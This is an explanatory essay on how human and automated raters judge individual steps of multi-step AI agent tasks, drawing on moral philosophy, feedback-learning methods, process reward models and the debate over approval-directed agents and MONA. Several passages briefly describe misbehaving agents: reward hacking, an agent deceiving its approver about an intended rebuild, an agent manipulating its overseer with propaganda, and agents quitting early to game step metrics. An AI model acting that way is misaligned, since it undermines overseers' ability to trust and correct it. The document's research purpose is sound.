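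*Securitists*, including Goldman (1978) and Douglas Portmore, excuse the reviewer only if no decision she could make now would get the review written. They call a later act *securable* if the person can now form an intention that would lead to it. Her own bad intentions are no excuse, since she can change them. Later failures that she cannot now prevent count as fixed facts, much like other people's behaviour.

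An agent that finishes half of its rebuilds might do so for either of two reasons. It might finish whenever it resolves to, but resolve to only half the time. In that case delete-and-rebuild is securable, and the agent ought to do it. Or it might lose track of the task half the time, even when it has firmly resolved to finish. Both agents have p = 0.5, and an approver who can't influence what they do next should refuse both. Asking for a commitment could help with the first agent, but the second needs an outside arrangement such as the automatic script.

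Securitism has an awkward consequence that Jacob Ross called the *nonratifiability problem*. In another version of the wedding story, Alice will go home and play video games if she declines, which is worth only 5. Working on her paper would be worth 15, but nothing she decides now will get her to do it. Since 5 is still better than −20, securitists recommend the plan "decline, go home, play games". But once she is at home, she can work on the paper, and she ought to. Securitists are therefore sure to withdraw their recommendation to play games before she can act on it, even if she does everything right until then. Cohen and Timmerman consider this a serious defect in a theory of duty.

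An approver may allow one step based on a forecast of the next, but having relied on that forecast is no reason to approve the next step later. For example, an approver might allow a deletion while expecting a careless rebuild without tests, because even that would be an improvement. When the agent requests approval for the rebuild, the approver should still ask for tests.

Timmerman and Cohen's own answer to the dispute, *hybridism*, uses two kinds of "ought". Their *Actualism and possibilism* describes Brandi, whose friend Ellen has invited her to a concert. Brandi could go and be supportive, but Ellen plays badly, and Brandi would get irritated and hurt Ellen. According to hybridists, Brandi morally ought to accept and practically ought to decline. She remains responsible for the support she could have given, but she limits the damage if she follows the practical "ought". The drawback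 is that a person who follows the practical advice sometimes does wrong on purpose, to keep herself from doing something worse. An approver can accept this split more easily than Brandi can, since the approver makes the practical decision and the duty to do better belongs to the agent.

### A probability in place of a fact

The views so far assume that there is a fact about what the person would do next. Cohen and Timmerman's *Probabilism* (2023) denies this for free choices. They argue that a choice is free only if what the person will do is unsettled until she acts. If it were already true that Procrastinate would skip the review, her later choice would not be free. Before she acts, there can be only a probability that she will write it, so she ought to take the immediate act with the highest expected value.

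Cohen and Timmerman give the example of a doctor, Stella, who can give a patient two injections. Both cure him, the first alone harms him, and with neither he stays ill. If the first injection alone would kill him, and he could otherwise live with the illness, a real chance that Stella will not give the second makes starting too risky. If the illness will kill him tomorrow anyway, the same risk is worth taking. Actualists handle the first case well, and possibilists handle the second well. Cohen and Timmerman claim to get both right by considering how much the patient could gain or lose as well as how likely Stella is to give the second injection.

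This is the same calculation as the action value. For Alice's wedding, attending is worth 20p − 20(1 − p), which exceeds the 15 for staying away only if she is more than 87.5% likely to stay sober. An approver can use the method without accepting its view of free will, because the numbers are the same whether the agent's later choice is still open or already settled but unknown. But as a theory of duty, it keeps some of actualism's leniency. An agent that finishes 90% of its rebuilds ought to delete the folder, while one that finishes only half of them may leave the stale build in place.

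The table applies each view to the agent that finishes half of its rebuilds, on the assumption that it could finish all of them.

| View | What decides the matter | Should the agent delete the folder? |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | The best plan it could carry out | Yes, and then rebuild: 10 |
| Actualism | What would follow this time | Yes if it would rebuild (10), no if it would not (−40) |
| Securitism | Whether it can now form an intention that secures the rebuild | Yes if it can; otherwise as for actualism |
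| Hybridism | The best plan for its duty, the actual outcome for guidance | Morally yes; practically no if it would not rebuild |
| Probabilism | The expected value | No: −15 |

An approver who knows only the probability cannot apply the actualist row directly. Averaging the row's two outcomes gives −15 again, so the approver would refuse. The table would also change if the agent always tried and half of the builds failed by chance. No decision by the agent could then make the plan reliable, so a possibilist who works with expected values, as Michael Zimmerman does, would also leave the folder alone.

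### Naive, sophisticated and resolute planners

Decision theorists approach the same problem from the planner's side, asking what people should do when they foresee that they will later prefer to abandon their plan. Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) is the classic treatment. Hey and Lotito's *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* distinguishes *naive* planners, who ignore this conflict, from *resolute* planners, who do not let it affect their behaviour, and *sophisticated* planners, who take it into account.

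A naive Procrastinate agrees, meaning to write the review, and then puts it off. A sophisticated one reasons backwards, using the procedure in *Sophisticated present bias*. She works out what she would do at the last moment, treats that as given, and then chooses the step before it. Since she would not write the review, she declines. A resolute Procrastinate agrees and writes the review because that was her plan.

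McClennen and David Gauthier argued that resolute planning can be rational even when a later step no longer benefits the agent. Their test case is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness, and the money arrives before it is time to drink. Most people would realise that they would have no reason to drink by then, so they could not sincerely intend to. A resolute person can form the intention, collect the money and drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people find it completely counterintuitive that drinking the toxin could be rational.

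Experiments with people have produced differing results on how common each type is. Hey and Lotito found that most of their subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and that very few were sophisticated. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, classified most of their subjects as resolute, a significant minority as sophisticated, and few as naive.

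Naive and resolute planners are hard to tell apart at the moment of approval, because both sincerely declare the same plan. A sophisticated planner asks to start only if it expects to finish, so its request is some evidence that it will. Whether AI agents keep to their plans is an empirical question, but an approver can often check beforehand whether the later step will still seem worthwhile when the agent reaches it. Once the folder is empty, a rebuild is worth 50 and stopping is worth 0, so the agent has no incentive to stop. Procrastinate, by contrast, will face a tedious job whose benefit goes to someone else.

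Approvers who review one step at a time are also planners. An approver who allows the deletion but then refuses the rebuild, perhaps because it downloads software from the internet, has caused the worst outcome through their own decisions. A sophisticated approver works out whether the rebuild would be acceptable before allowing the deletion.

### Does the intention itself matter?

An approver might ask what an agent intends because the intention may help predict what the agent will do next, or because it may make the step itself right or wrong.

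Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) shows how closely an act and its aim can be connected, using the example of a man pumping poisoned water into a house's tank. With the same movements, he is moving his arm, pumping, filling the tank and poisoning the household. If he is repeatedly asked "Why?", his answers give wider descriptions of what he is doing. Similarly, an agent that runs a delete command may be both clearing out stale files and rebuilding the program. But Anscombe also observed that someone can be doing something that takes time and never finish it. "It is rebuilding the program" can be true of an agent that deletes the files and then stops, so an approver who correctly describes the agent's aim still has to predict whether it will finish.

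Many philosophers believe that an intention can make an otherwise acceptable act wrong. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, it can be worse to cause harm as a means or an end than to cause the same harm as a side effect. Judith Jarvis Thomson rejected this view. In one example, a dying patient in great pain wants a drug that will relieve the pain and also cause death. Thomson found it absurd that the doctor's permission to give the drug should depend on whether the doctor aimed at the relief or the death. *Intentions, Permissibility and the Reasons for Which We Act* quotes her general thesis that a person's intention is "irrelevant to the question whether X may do alpha". In her view, a doctor who enjoys the thought of the patient's death is a bad person but may still give the drug.

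T. M. Scanlon's half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* describes a case very close to an approver's. A military commander asks the prime minister whether a raid on a munitions factory would be permissible. The raid would kill civilians who live nearby, and their deaths would probably also weaken public support for the war. Scanlon thinks it would be strange for the prime minister to reply that the answer depends on whether the commander would intend those deaths. In his view, the prime minister should ask whether the factory is a proper military target, whether the planners have taken enough care, and whether the expected deaths are proportionate. He thinks bombing civilians to spread terror is wrong because it lacks any such justification. According to Scanlon, people appeal to intention because they confuse deciding what to do with judging how someone else decided.

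The dispute continues. S. Matthew Liao, in *Intentions and Moral Permissibility* (2012), argues that the examples contain confounding factors that weaken them as evidence. Holton grants that it is initially compelling to look at the act and its consequences rather than the person's intentions. He nevertheless tries to clarify the older doctrine by studying moral resolutions, which help people resist gradual slippage.

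An approver can leave this question open, because Thomson's and Scanlon's examples hold the consequences fixed. The drug will kill the patient whatever the doctor hopes for. An agent mid-task still has choices to make, and its aims will affect them. A missile lands where the commander aimed it, but a bomber crew that wants to kill civilians may change course if the civilians have fled. In his later book *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon accepted that intentions can matter because they help predict what an agent will do.

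In the airline case, too, the agent's aim matters because it makes a later downgrade more likely. If the booking system made that downgrade impossible, an approver worried only about the downgrade could allow the cabin upgrade without asking what it was for.

Scanlon describes another way an intention can matter. Someone tells his troubles to a friend who seems sympathetic but is collecting material for a comic novel. The friend does wrong by letting him keep talking under an assumption the friend knows is false. An agent does the same if it gets permission to delete a folder by promising a rebuild it doesn't intend to do. The approver has grounds for complaint even if a colleague happens to restore the folder and nobody loses anything. When an approver allows a step because of a declared plan, the plan becomes part of what the approver agreed to, so an agent that changes its mind should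 ask again.

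## What do human and automated raters assume will follow a step?

Anyone who scores a single step assumes something about the steps after it, even if nobody writes that down. For the agent that finishes half of its rebuilds, deleting the build folder is worth 10 if the rater assumes a perfect rebuild, −15 if the rater assumes the agent's usual record, and −40 if the rater assumes no rebuild. People who train or supervise agents with such scores need to know which assumption their raters are making.

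### Praise and scolding from human trainers

Some early methods for training software agents treated human praise and criticism as a reward to be added up over the task. This often produced loops in which the agent repeatedly collected praise, as MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone proposed a different reading in 2008 with TAMER, short for "training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement". They assumed that a trainer who praises a step has already considered where it leads. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this by assuming that the trainer has a desired policy in mind and that the feedback on a step roughly equals its action value if the agent follows that policy afterwards.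 A TAMER agent learns to predict the feedback and picks the step with the highest prediction. It doesn't look ahead, because the trainer is assumed to have done so.

The desired policy doesn't depend on how the agent behaves, so a trainer who wants the agent to delete and rebuild will give the deletion 10 whether the agent finishes every rebuild or none, much as a possibilist would. Adding up such feedback can favor harmful behavior. If the agent deletes the folder and then stops, the trainer gives 10 for the deletion and 0 for stopping. The total is 10, higher than the 0 for leaving the folder alone, although the team has lost 40.

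MacGlashan and colleagues doubted that trainers ignore the agent's current behaviour. They asked online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs made a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted path. After every move, the participant set a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (praise and treats).

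Each dog was scripted to behave for two rounds as the participant had been led to expect, and then to take the detour in the third. All participants therefore saw the same first move in the third round, and only the dog's past differed. They scored this move 9.8 on average if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The score for bad dogs differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

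Based on this result, MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH ("convergent actor-critic by humans"), which treats feedback as the advantage of a step over the agent's current policy. This would explain why trainers praise a good step less once the agent takes it every time, but it doesn't fully match the results. When an alright dog makes its usual detour, it is following its policy, so the advantage is 0, yet participants clearly punished it. Nor did they judge only by an ideal policy, since they would then have punished the detour in all three groups. They seem to have compared the dog both with its own past behavior and with what it should have done.

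COACH learned five behaviours on a small wheeled robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. But one of the paper's authors did the training and used strategies that suit COACH.

If COACH describes people correctly, praise for a step means only that the step was better than what the agent usually does. An approver who is used to an agent that deletes folders without backing them up may be pleased when it copies half of the files first. That reaction is useful in training, but it would be a poor reason to allow the deletion.

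### When the trainer and the method disagree

A learning method can fail because the trainer means something by the feedback other than what the method assumes. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem for three kinds of feedback: the step's immediate reward, a 1 or 0 for whether the step matches the trainer's target policy, and the advantage. It also proposes a variant, E-COACH, which uses the discount factor to give later steps less weight.

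| Feedback | TAMER | Original COACH | E-COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | Performs badly | Can settle on a worse policy | Converges |
| Match with the target policy | Works if the agent explores enough | Can settle on a worse policy | Converges |
| Advantage | Unclear in theory; mixed results in tests | Should converge | Converges |

In the first row, TAMER ends up behaving like a myopic approver and would never delete the build folder.

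The original COACH fails because it ignores discounting. In an example from Shah and colleagues, one route gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while the other gives 10 at once. The slower route is better only if the discount factor is above 0.6, but COACH takes it regardless. This flaw does no harm in a task where later rewards count in full. The convergence proofs for E-COACH assume a perfectly consistent trainer, and they show only that the policy settles where small changes no longer help, which need not be the best policy overall.

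According to Zhang and colleagues, some human trainers mostly reward good steps and ignore bad ones, while others mostly punish bad steps and ignore good ones. Experience with training pets can influence which approach they take. Zhang and colleagues also describe a study in which Cederborg and colleagues changed what a trainer's silence meant by telling some trainers that it counted as praise and others that it counted as criticism. The designer of an approval prompt could likewise tell approvers whether to assume that the agent will finish its plan, so that they don't have to guess.

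### Choosing between two clips

Many later systems learn from comparisons. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one, and a program infers which rewards would explain the choices. Developers have usually assumed that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Under this assumption, nothing that happens after a clip ends affects the choice, so it is a form of myopic approval applied to a few steps at a time.

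*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) challenges the assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. It describes one clip of a car speeding towards a wall and another of a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because the car hasn't lost any reward yet, but most people would surely prefer the second.

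One proposal is that people choose the clip with the lower *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Suppose an agent has to reach a goal and each move gives a reward of −1. In one clip it moves two squares closer, and in the other it moves two squares away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, but the regret differs. It is 0 for the first clip. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) calculates a regret of 4 for the second, because the agent has wasted two moves and needs two more to get back.

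Regret scores a step as if the best possible policy chose every later step. Deleting a build folder has a regret of 0 if that policy always rebuilds successfully, even if the agent being rated rarely does.

To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move usually cost a dollar or two. The final data contained 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted them better than summed reward did, with a prediction loss of 0.57 against 0.62. Lower is better, and guessing scores 0.69. The regret model assigned a probability of roughly 57% to the choices people made, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model and 50% for a coin toss. The difference is real but small, and much of what people chose remains unexplained.

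Agents trained on these preferences with small amounts of data reached near-optimal behaviour more often under the regret model than under the summed-reward model. With large amounts of data, they always reached it under both. The participants had practised the game, and the researchers had removed those who scored poorly on a test of understanding, so the remaining participants could judge where a clip was heading better than a newcomer could. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that summed reward remains popular partly because it is simpler to learn from.

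A rater may be wrong about what comes next. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A rater who believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right may prefer to see it go left. If the grid does not work that way, a program that interprets the choice through regret, and is designed on the assumption that the rater knows the grid, will infer that the rater wants the robot on the left.

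The same could happen with the build folder. A rater who trusts the agent to rebuild will approve of the deletion. If a program has data showing that the agent seldom rebuilds, and assumes the rater knows this, it will infer from the approval that the rater prefers the folder empty.

Marklund and Van Roy suggest scoring a clip by its rewards so far plus whatever the rater expects to follow, whether or not that expectation is correct. The program then learns separately what the rater wants and what the rater believes. They prove that, under certain conditions, this recovers the rater's goals even when the rater's beliefs are mistaken. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adopts the same model of choice, and its title describes the danger. For example, a chess player who likes clips in which the opponent loses a queen values the capture only as a way to win the game.

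### Grading a step by finishing the task from there

A *step grader*, which the literature calls a process reward model, scores the intermediate steps of a task. Paying people to label enough steps to train one is expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a cheaper method for mathematics. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and measures this by having a language model, the *completer*, finish the solution several times from that step.

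Suppose a solution could continue with any of three steps, and the completer makes eight attempts from each.

| Step | Correct answers out of 8 | Soft score | Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The soft score is the share of attempts that succeed. The hard score is 1 if any attempt succeeds, so it treats A and B as equally good. Roughly, the soft score measures what an agent will probably do, while the hard score measures what it could do. If the completer succeeds from a step only 10% of the time, that step still has a 57% chance of a hard score of 1 with eight attempts.

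Wang and colleagues trained their grader on hard scores because this was technically simpler. Training a small model, Mistral-7B, with the grader's scores raised its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 77.9% to 84.1%. Training with a grader that scored only the complete solution raised it to 81.8%.

The scores depend on the completer, which may be a different model from the one that wrote the solution. A completer can also reach the right answer by correcting a bad step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) searches for the first error in a solution by repeatedly halving it. If even one completion from the halfway point reaches the right answer, the method treats everything up to there as correct, even if the completer fixed an earlier mistake. To avoid crediting such mistakes, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling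 via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to check whether a completion succeeded only by revising or rejecting the step being scored. If so, that completion counts as a failure for the step.

The mistaken credit is less serious in mathematics than in an agent's work, because a completer can correct a wrong equation but can't unsend an email. Sampling completions of an agent's task also requires a safe copy of the environment. If the completer carries out an unwanted plan that earns a high final score, the steps leading to it will score well too.

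### Which policy should do the finishing?

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that the agent's own policy is a poor choice for finishing the task when scoring steps for training, even though its continuation is the one that will actually follow. An agent that almost always fails will fail after good and bad steps alike, so its completions reveal little about the step. Standard training on final outcomes also already uses the agent's own advantages, so adding them again as step scores changes nothing.

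*Rewarding Progress* measures a step's *progress*, the change in the chance of success from before the step to after it, assuming that a separate policy, the *prover*, continues from each point. This is the step's advantage under the prover. During training, it is added to the ordinary score for the final outcome.

One way to make a stronger prover is to let the agent try K times and keep the best attempt. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q and the prover can recognise a correct answer, it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. Suppose a single attempt has a 10% chance of success at first. A useful step raises this to 30%, restating the question leaves it at 10%, and a mistake lowers it to 5%. The table gives the progress, in percentage points, that each prover would record.

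| Step | One attempt | Best of 4 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful step | +20 | +42 | 0 |
| Restating the question | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistake | −5 | −16 | about 0 |

The best-of-4 prover separates the steps most clearly. The best-of-128 prover succeeds almost every time wherever it starts, so all steps look alike. The steps are the same in every column, so a step's apparent value depends on which prover is assumed to continue from it.

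Setlur and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with Google's Gemma models. When they used a grader to guide a search for solutions, best-of-4 provers worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. For the largest model, which had 27 billion parameters, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than a 27-billion-parameter one. In training, scoring each step by its progress gave more than 6% higher accuracy than scoring only the final answer, and the models needed five to six times less data.

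They also tried rewarding each step by a strong prover's chance of solving the problem from there, instead of by how much the step changed that chance. The models trained this way only rephrased the question. A strong prover can solve a problem from its restatement, so every restatement earned a high score.

A prover that is good for training may be unsuitable for approving actions. Setlur and colleagues want to show a model which steps are worth learning, so it helps to assume a somewhat better continuation than the model can manage. An approver needs a forecast for the actual agent. A deletion that is worthwhile under a prover that finishes nine rebuilds in ten is a mistake for an agent that finishes half.

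### Grading the steps of agents that use tools

Since 2025, researchers have extended step grading from mathematics to agents that search the web, run commands and serve customers. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 runs by five models and had people label all 8,509 agent steps. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, −1 if it is wrong or harmful, and 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference, such as opening a valid link that returns an error. Two people labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps.

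Fan and colleagues then asked 20 language models to label the same steps. The best, a version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash that reasons before it answers, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps, but it correctly identified the first error, or the absence of any error, in only 65.8% of runs. The 20 don't include the strongest models of late 2026, so current models can probably do better. But the graders had an advantage over an approver because they saw the whole run, including everything that followed the step.

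Steps labeled 0 were the hardest to grade, and the models tended to mark them as good. Fan and colleagues explain that it often becomes clear only later whether such a step was useful, for example when the agent does or doesn't use what it found. Searching and reading early in a task can therefore be hard to grade even in hindsight.

Their results also show that the share of correct steps can be misleading. The smallest of the five agents finished the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it gave up early on difficult tasks, which left it less time to make mistakes. A rater who rewarded a high share of correct steps would therefore encourage agents to give up early.

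*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), which covers agents that operate ordinary desktop software, also derives its step scores from completed runs. Such a grader can use what the agent actually did next instead of assuming it, though a single run may have succeeded by luck. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) comes closer to an approver's position, because it splits runs from four existing benchmarks into separate decisions and tests whether a grader can tell right from wrong actions at each one.

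### Steps that come after a mistake

If an agent deletes the wrong folder, notices the mistake and restores the folder from a backup, whether the restoration counts as a good step depends on the labelling rule.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels the solution up to and including each step, rather than the step alone, so once an error appears, every longer version of the solution also counts as wrong. This is a sensible way to find the first error in a proof, but it gives no credit for recovering from that error. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) instead counts a step as wrong if it builds on a mistake, and as right if it corrects the mistake or starts afresh without error.

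Fan and colleagues take a similar approach for agents. Every step that depends on an error gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to an unrelated part of the task, and a suitable correction gets +1. To test this rule, they had graders pick the best of eight attempts at a set of research questions. Removing the rule lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 50.9% for one grader and from 58.5% to 52.8% for another, but raised it from 49.1% to 52.8% for a third. They suggest that the rule helps only graders that can reliably trace how one error leads to others.

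The mistake has already happened, so an approver only has to decide whether to allow the next step. Refusing the restoration because the run contains an error would leave the folder missing.

### Assuming that the agent will do nothing more

Some designers make the opposite assumption from TAMER's. To discourage an agent from disturbing its surroundings unnecessarily, they subtract a *side-effect penalty* from its reward. One common version compares two imagined futures for each step. In one, the agent takes the step and then does nothing. In the other, it does nothing from that moment on. The more the futures differ, the larger the penalty. This comparison is called the *stepwise inaction baseline*.

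Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind discuss an agent that has to open a door to leave the house and should shut it afterwards. If the penalty for opening the door is calculated as though the agent will then do nothing, the agent is penalized for leaving the door open all day, even if it shuts the door seconds later.

Once the door is open, the comparison is with leaving it open, so the agent can walk away without further penalty. Shutting the door would change that future, and the agent would receive a second penalty if every difference counts. The method thus penalizes opening the door too heavily and gives the agent no reason to shut it, even though shutting it would have made the opening harmless.

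Designers can instead compare the present with a world in which the agent had done nothing since the start of the task. The door would be shut in that world, so shutting it removes the penalty. But this version also rewards undoing useful work. If the task was to repair a broken server, the server would still be broken in the comparison world, so the agent could reduce its penalty by breaking it again.

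For the build folder, the stepwise version sets the completion probability to 0, however careful the agent is. One clear merit of this assumption is that the agent cannot lower the penalty by promising to rebuild. Making a backup first does lower the penalty, because the copy would still exist if the agent stopped.

| Method | Assumed continuation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | The trainer's ideal policy | Credits a step with a good ending that the agent won't deliver |
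| COACH | The agent's current policy | Praises a poor step because the agent usually does worse |
| Summed reward of a clip | Nothing after the clip counts | Prefers the car that is about to crash |
| Regret | The best possible policy | Mistakes a rater's false belief for a goal |
| Sampled completions | Whatever the completer does | Credits a wrong step that the completer repairs |
| Progress under a prover | The prover's policy | Misses progress if the prover is too strong or too weak |
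| Labels based on the first error | No recovery | Marks a repair as wrong |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | The agent does nothing more | Overcharges for temporary effects and gives no reason to undo them |

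## How does approving one action at a time limit multi-step tasks?

An approver can avoid forecasting what the agent will do next by allowing only steps that preserve everything the agent has achieved so far. An approver who follows this rule will never lose a working build. But some tasks require undoing earlier progress, and no agent can finish those under this rule, however capable it is.

### Tasks that get worse before they get better

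Rubik's cube is one of these tasks. The natural approach is to put the pieces in place one at a time, but the player generally has to move placed pieces again to position the rest. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, calls a set of subgoals *serializable* if a solver can achieve them in some order without ever undoing an earlier one. The General Problem Solver, an early AI program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, requires serializable subgoals. Korf knew of no usable set for the cube, and every published solution temporarily undid earlier work.

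A better measure of progress might help the approver decide which setbacks to allow, but one can be hard to find. Korf looked for one on a smaller cube, two pieces wide, which has 3,674,160 arrangements. A program worked out how many twists each arrangement needed, which was 8.76 on average and never more than 11. Korf then tried four plausible measures of progress, such as the number of pieces in the right position and orientation. At almost every score, the average distance from the solution was within 10% of 8.76 twists. The arrangements that looked closest to solved were further away than average. An approver who allowed only twists that raised one of these scores would have had no useful guidance.

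In principle, the number of twists still needed is a perfect measure of progress. Each twist in a shortest solution lowers it by one, so an approver who knew it could judge every twist separately. But the only way Korf knew to find this number was exhaustive search. For the full cube, a computer trying a million twists a second would need about 700,000 years on average to find a solution that way.

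Korf avoided this problem by having the solver treat a fixed sequence of moves, called a *macro*, as a single move. A macro may disturb finished pieces, but by the end it has put them all back and added one more. *A Program That Learns to Solve Rubik's Cube* (Korf, 1982) describes a set of 238 macros, each between 1 and 16 twists long, that solves the full cube.

An approver who looks at the cube only between macros sees steady progress and never has to allow a setback. Submitting `rm -rf build && npm run build` as one request has the same effect. Being unable to intervene halfway hardly matters on the cube, because a twist always does the same thing. But a rebuild can fail after the old build has been deleted, so joining the commands hides the setback without making it any safer.

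Sometimes a different set of subgoals removes the setback. Korf mentions programs that stacked toy blocks and kept having to undo their work. They could have avoided this by adding one subgoal, putting the bottom block on the table first. Similarly, a traveller can avoid a setback by booking the new ticket before cancelling the old one. However, *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) cites a 1992 proof by Bylander that determining whether suitable macros exist is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists believe such problems have no efficient general solution. An approver who refuses all setbacks therefore can't always tell in advance which tasks the rule will block.

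### An agent that follows its overseer's ratings

Alternatively, the approver can look ahead. In 2014, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed building agents entirely around this kind of judgement. An *approval-directed agent* estimates how highly its overseer, after thinking at length, would rate each possible step. It then takes the step with the highest expected rating, rather than the one it predicts will best achieve a goal.

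An agent that needs approval for each action can still carry out long plans, because the overseer can rate a step by where it leads. If the overseer expects nine rebuilds in ten to succeed, they rate deleting the build folder 5 and leaving it alone 0, so the agent deletes it. Once the folder is empty, the overseer rates rebuilding above stopping, and the agent rebuilds. An overseer who knows one of Korf's 16-twist macros can also approve each twist, including those that disturb pieces already solved.

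The ratings have to reflect how much better one option is than another. Christiano imagines an agent deciding whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, while the overseer knows for certain whether it will. If the overseer always gives 1 to the best option and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses. The same problem arises with the build folder. If the overseer knows whether a rebuild will succeed and the agent thinks success is 75% likely, the expected rating is 0.75 for deleting the folder and 0.25 for leaving it alone. The agent deletes it, although deletion loses 2.5 on average.

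Christiano accepted that the method limits what an agent can do. The agent takes a step only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so a chess program would play the moves its overseer believes are good, even when better ones exist. In return, he expected mistakes to be milder. An overseer who rates steps superficially would get a half-hearted agent, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might work against its users and hide the problem.

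### Who should do the forecasting?

Training an agent this way is called *myopic optimisation*. It reinforces each step using only that step's score, not later rewards. In 2020, AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that this approach had a large drawback and no clear safety benefit, while AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defended the approach.

Ngo's first concern was the burden on the approver. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people only have to recognise a good result, and the agent works out which of its steps led there. Under myopic optimisation, the approver has to know in advance which steps will turn out well. For example, when an agent sends an email, an ordinary trainer can give it 0 and reward it later if a helpful reply arrives. An approver whose score is the only feedback on that step has to decide immediately whether the email was good. Shah replied that somebody has to make long-range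 forecasts anyway, since nobody can wait a hundred years to score an action, and that people should not leave the forecasting to an agent whose idea of "good" they can't yet trust.

Ngo also showed that approval scores can be turned into ordinary rewards. Let M(s, a) be the approval for step a in state s. Define the reward for that step as

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the steps a′ available there. An agent that maximises its total reward under R will then prefer the same steps as an agent that simply takes the step with the highest M. In other words, M is the action value that belongs to R under the best policy.

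Suppose the approver gives 5 to deleting the build folder and 0 to leaving it alone. Once the folder is empty, the approver gives 45 to rebuilding and 0 to stopping. With γ = 1, the reward for deletion is 5 − 45 = −40, and the reward for rebuilding is 45 − 0 = 45. These rewards match the original figures of a loss of 40 followed by a 90% chance of gaining 50. Ngo concluded that if planning ahead helps an agent earn the reward, it also helps the agent predict the approval. Myopic training would therefore not necessarily produce an agent that ignores the long term.

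Shah agreed with that conclusion, and with the conversion when the scores are perfect. His defence was that when scores are imperfect, small errors in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, while small errors in approval probably won't.

Suppose a faulty check gives a score of 500 for a worthless step in one rare situation, which the agent can reach only through ten strange detours. In ordinary training, the 500 counts towards all ten detours, so the agent learns to take them. In myopic training, the error affects only what the agent does when it is already in that situation. Each detour is scored separately, and an approver who sees no reason for it will score it low. Shah's own example was a boat in a racing game that learned to go round in circles collecting points. A person approving each action would not have approved of the circling.

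Ngo doubted that the protection would hold for a capable agent. To train an agent to do difficult things, an approver must forecast results in detail, and those forecasts can be wrong or even influence the approver. He imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To score the first paragraph, the approver predicts the rest of the book, which contains pro-AI propaganda. The predicted propaganda persuades the approver, who then gives the first paragraph a higher score.

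The main remaining disagreement was whether people can judge a step without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they plausibly could if the overseer was more capable than the agent, perhaps with help from other AI systems. They also discussed a compromise in which the approver watches the whole task before scoring each step. That would solve the email problem, but Ngo pointed out that it brings back the incentive for manipulation, because early steps that lead the approver to admire the final result would all score well.

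### How MONA separates learning from forecasting

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma, senior author Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method and tested it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that requires combining at least two steps. The airline agent's upgrade followed by a flight change fits this description if the airline objects to the result.

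In every state s, ordinary training looks for the step a that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards.

MONA replaces the second part with an approver's judgement and maximises

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a).

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is the approval, an estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. Both formulas include the future value of a step. In ordinary training, the agent learns that value from the rewards it later receives, however it obtained them, while MONA uses someone else's forecast.

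How far ahead the score looks and how far back rewards travel are therefore separate choices, as the build folder shows.

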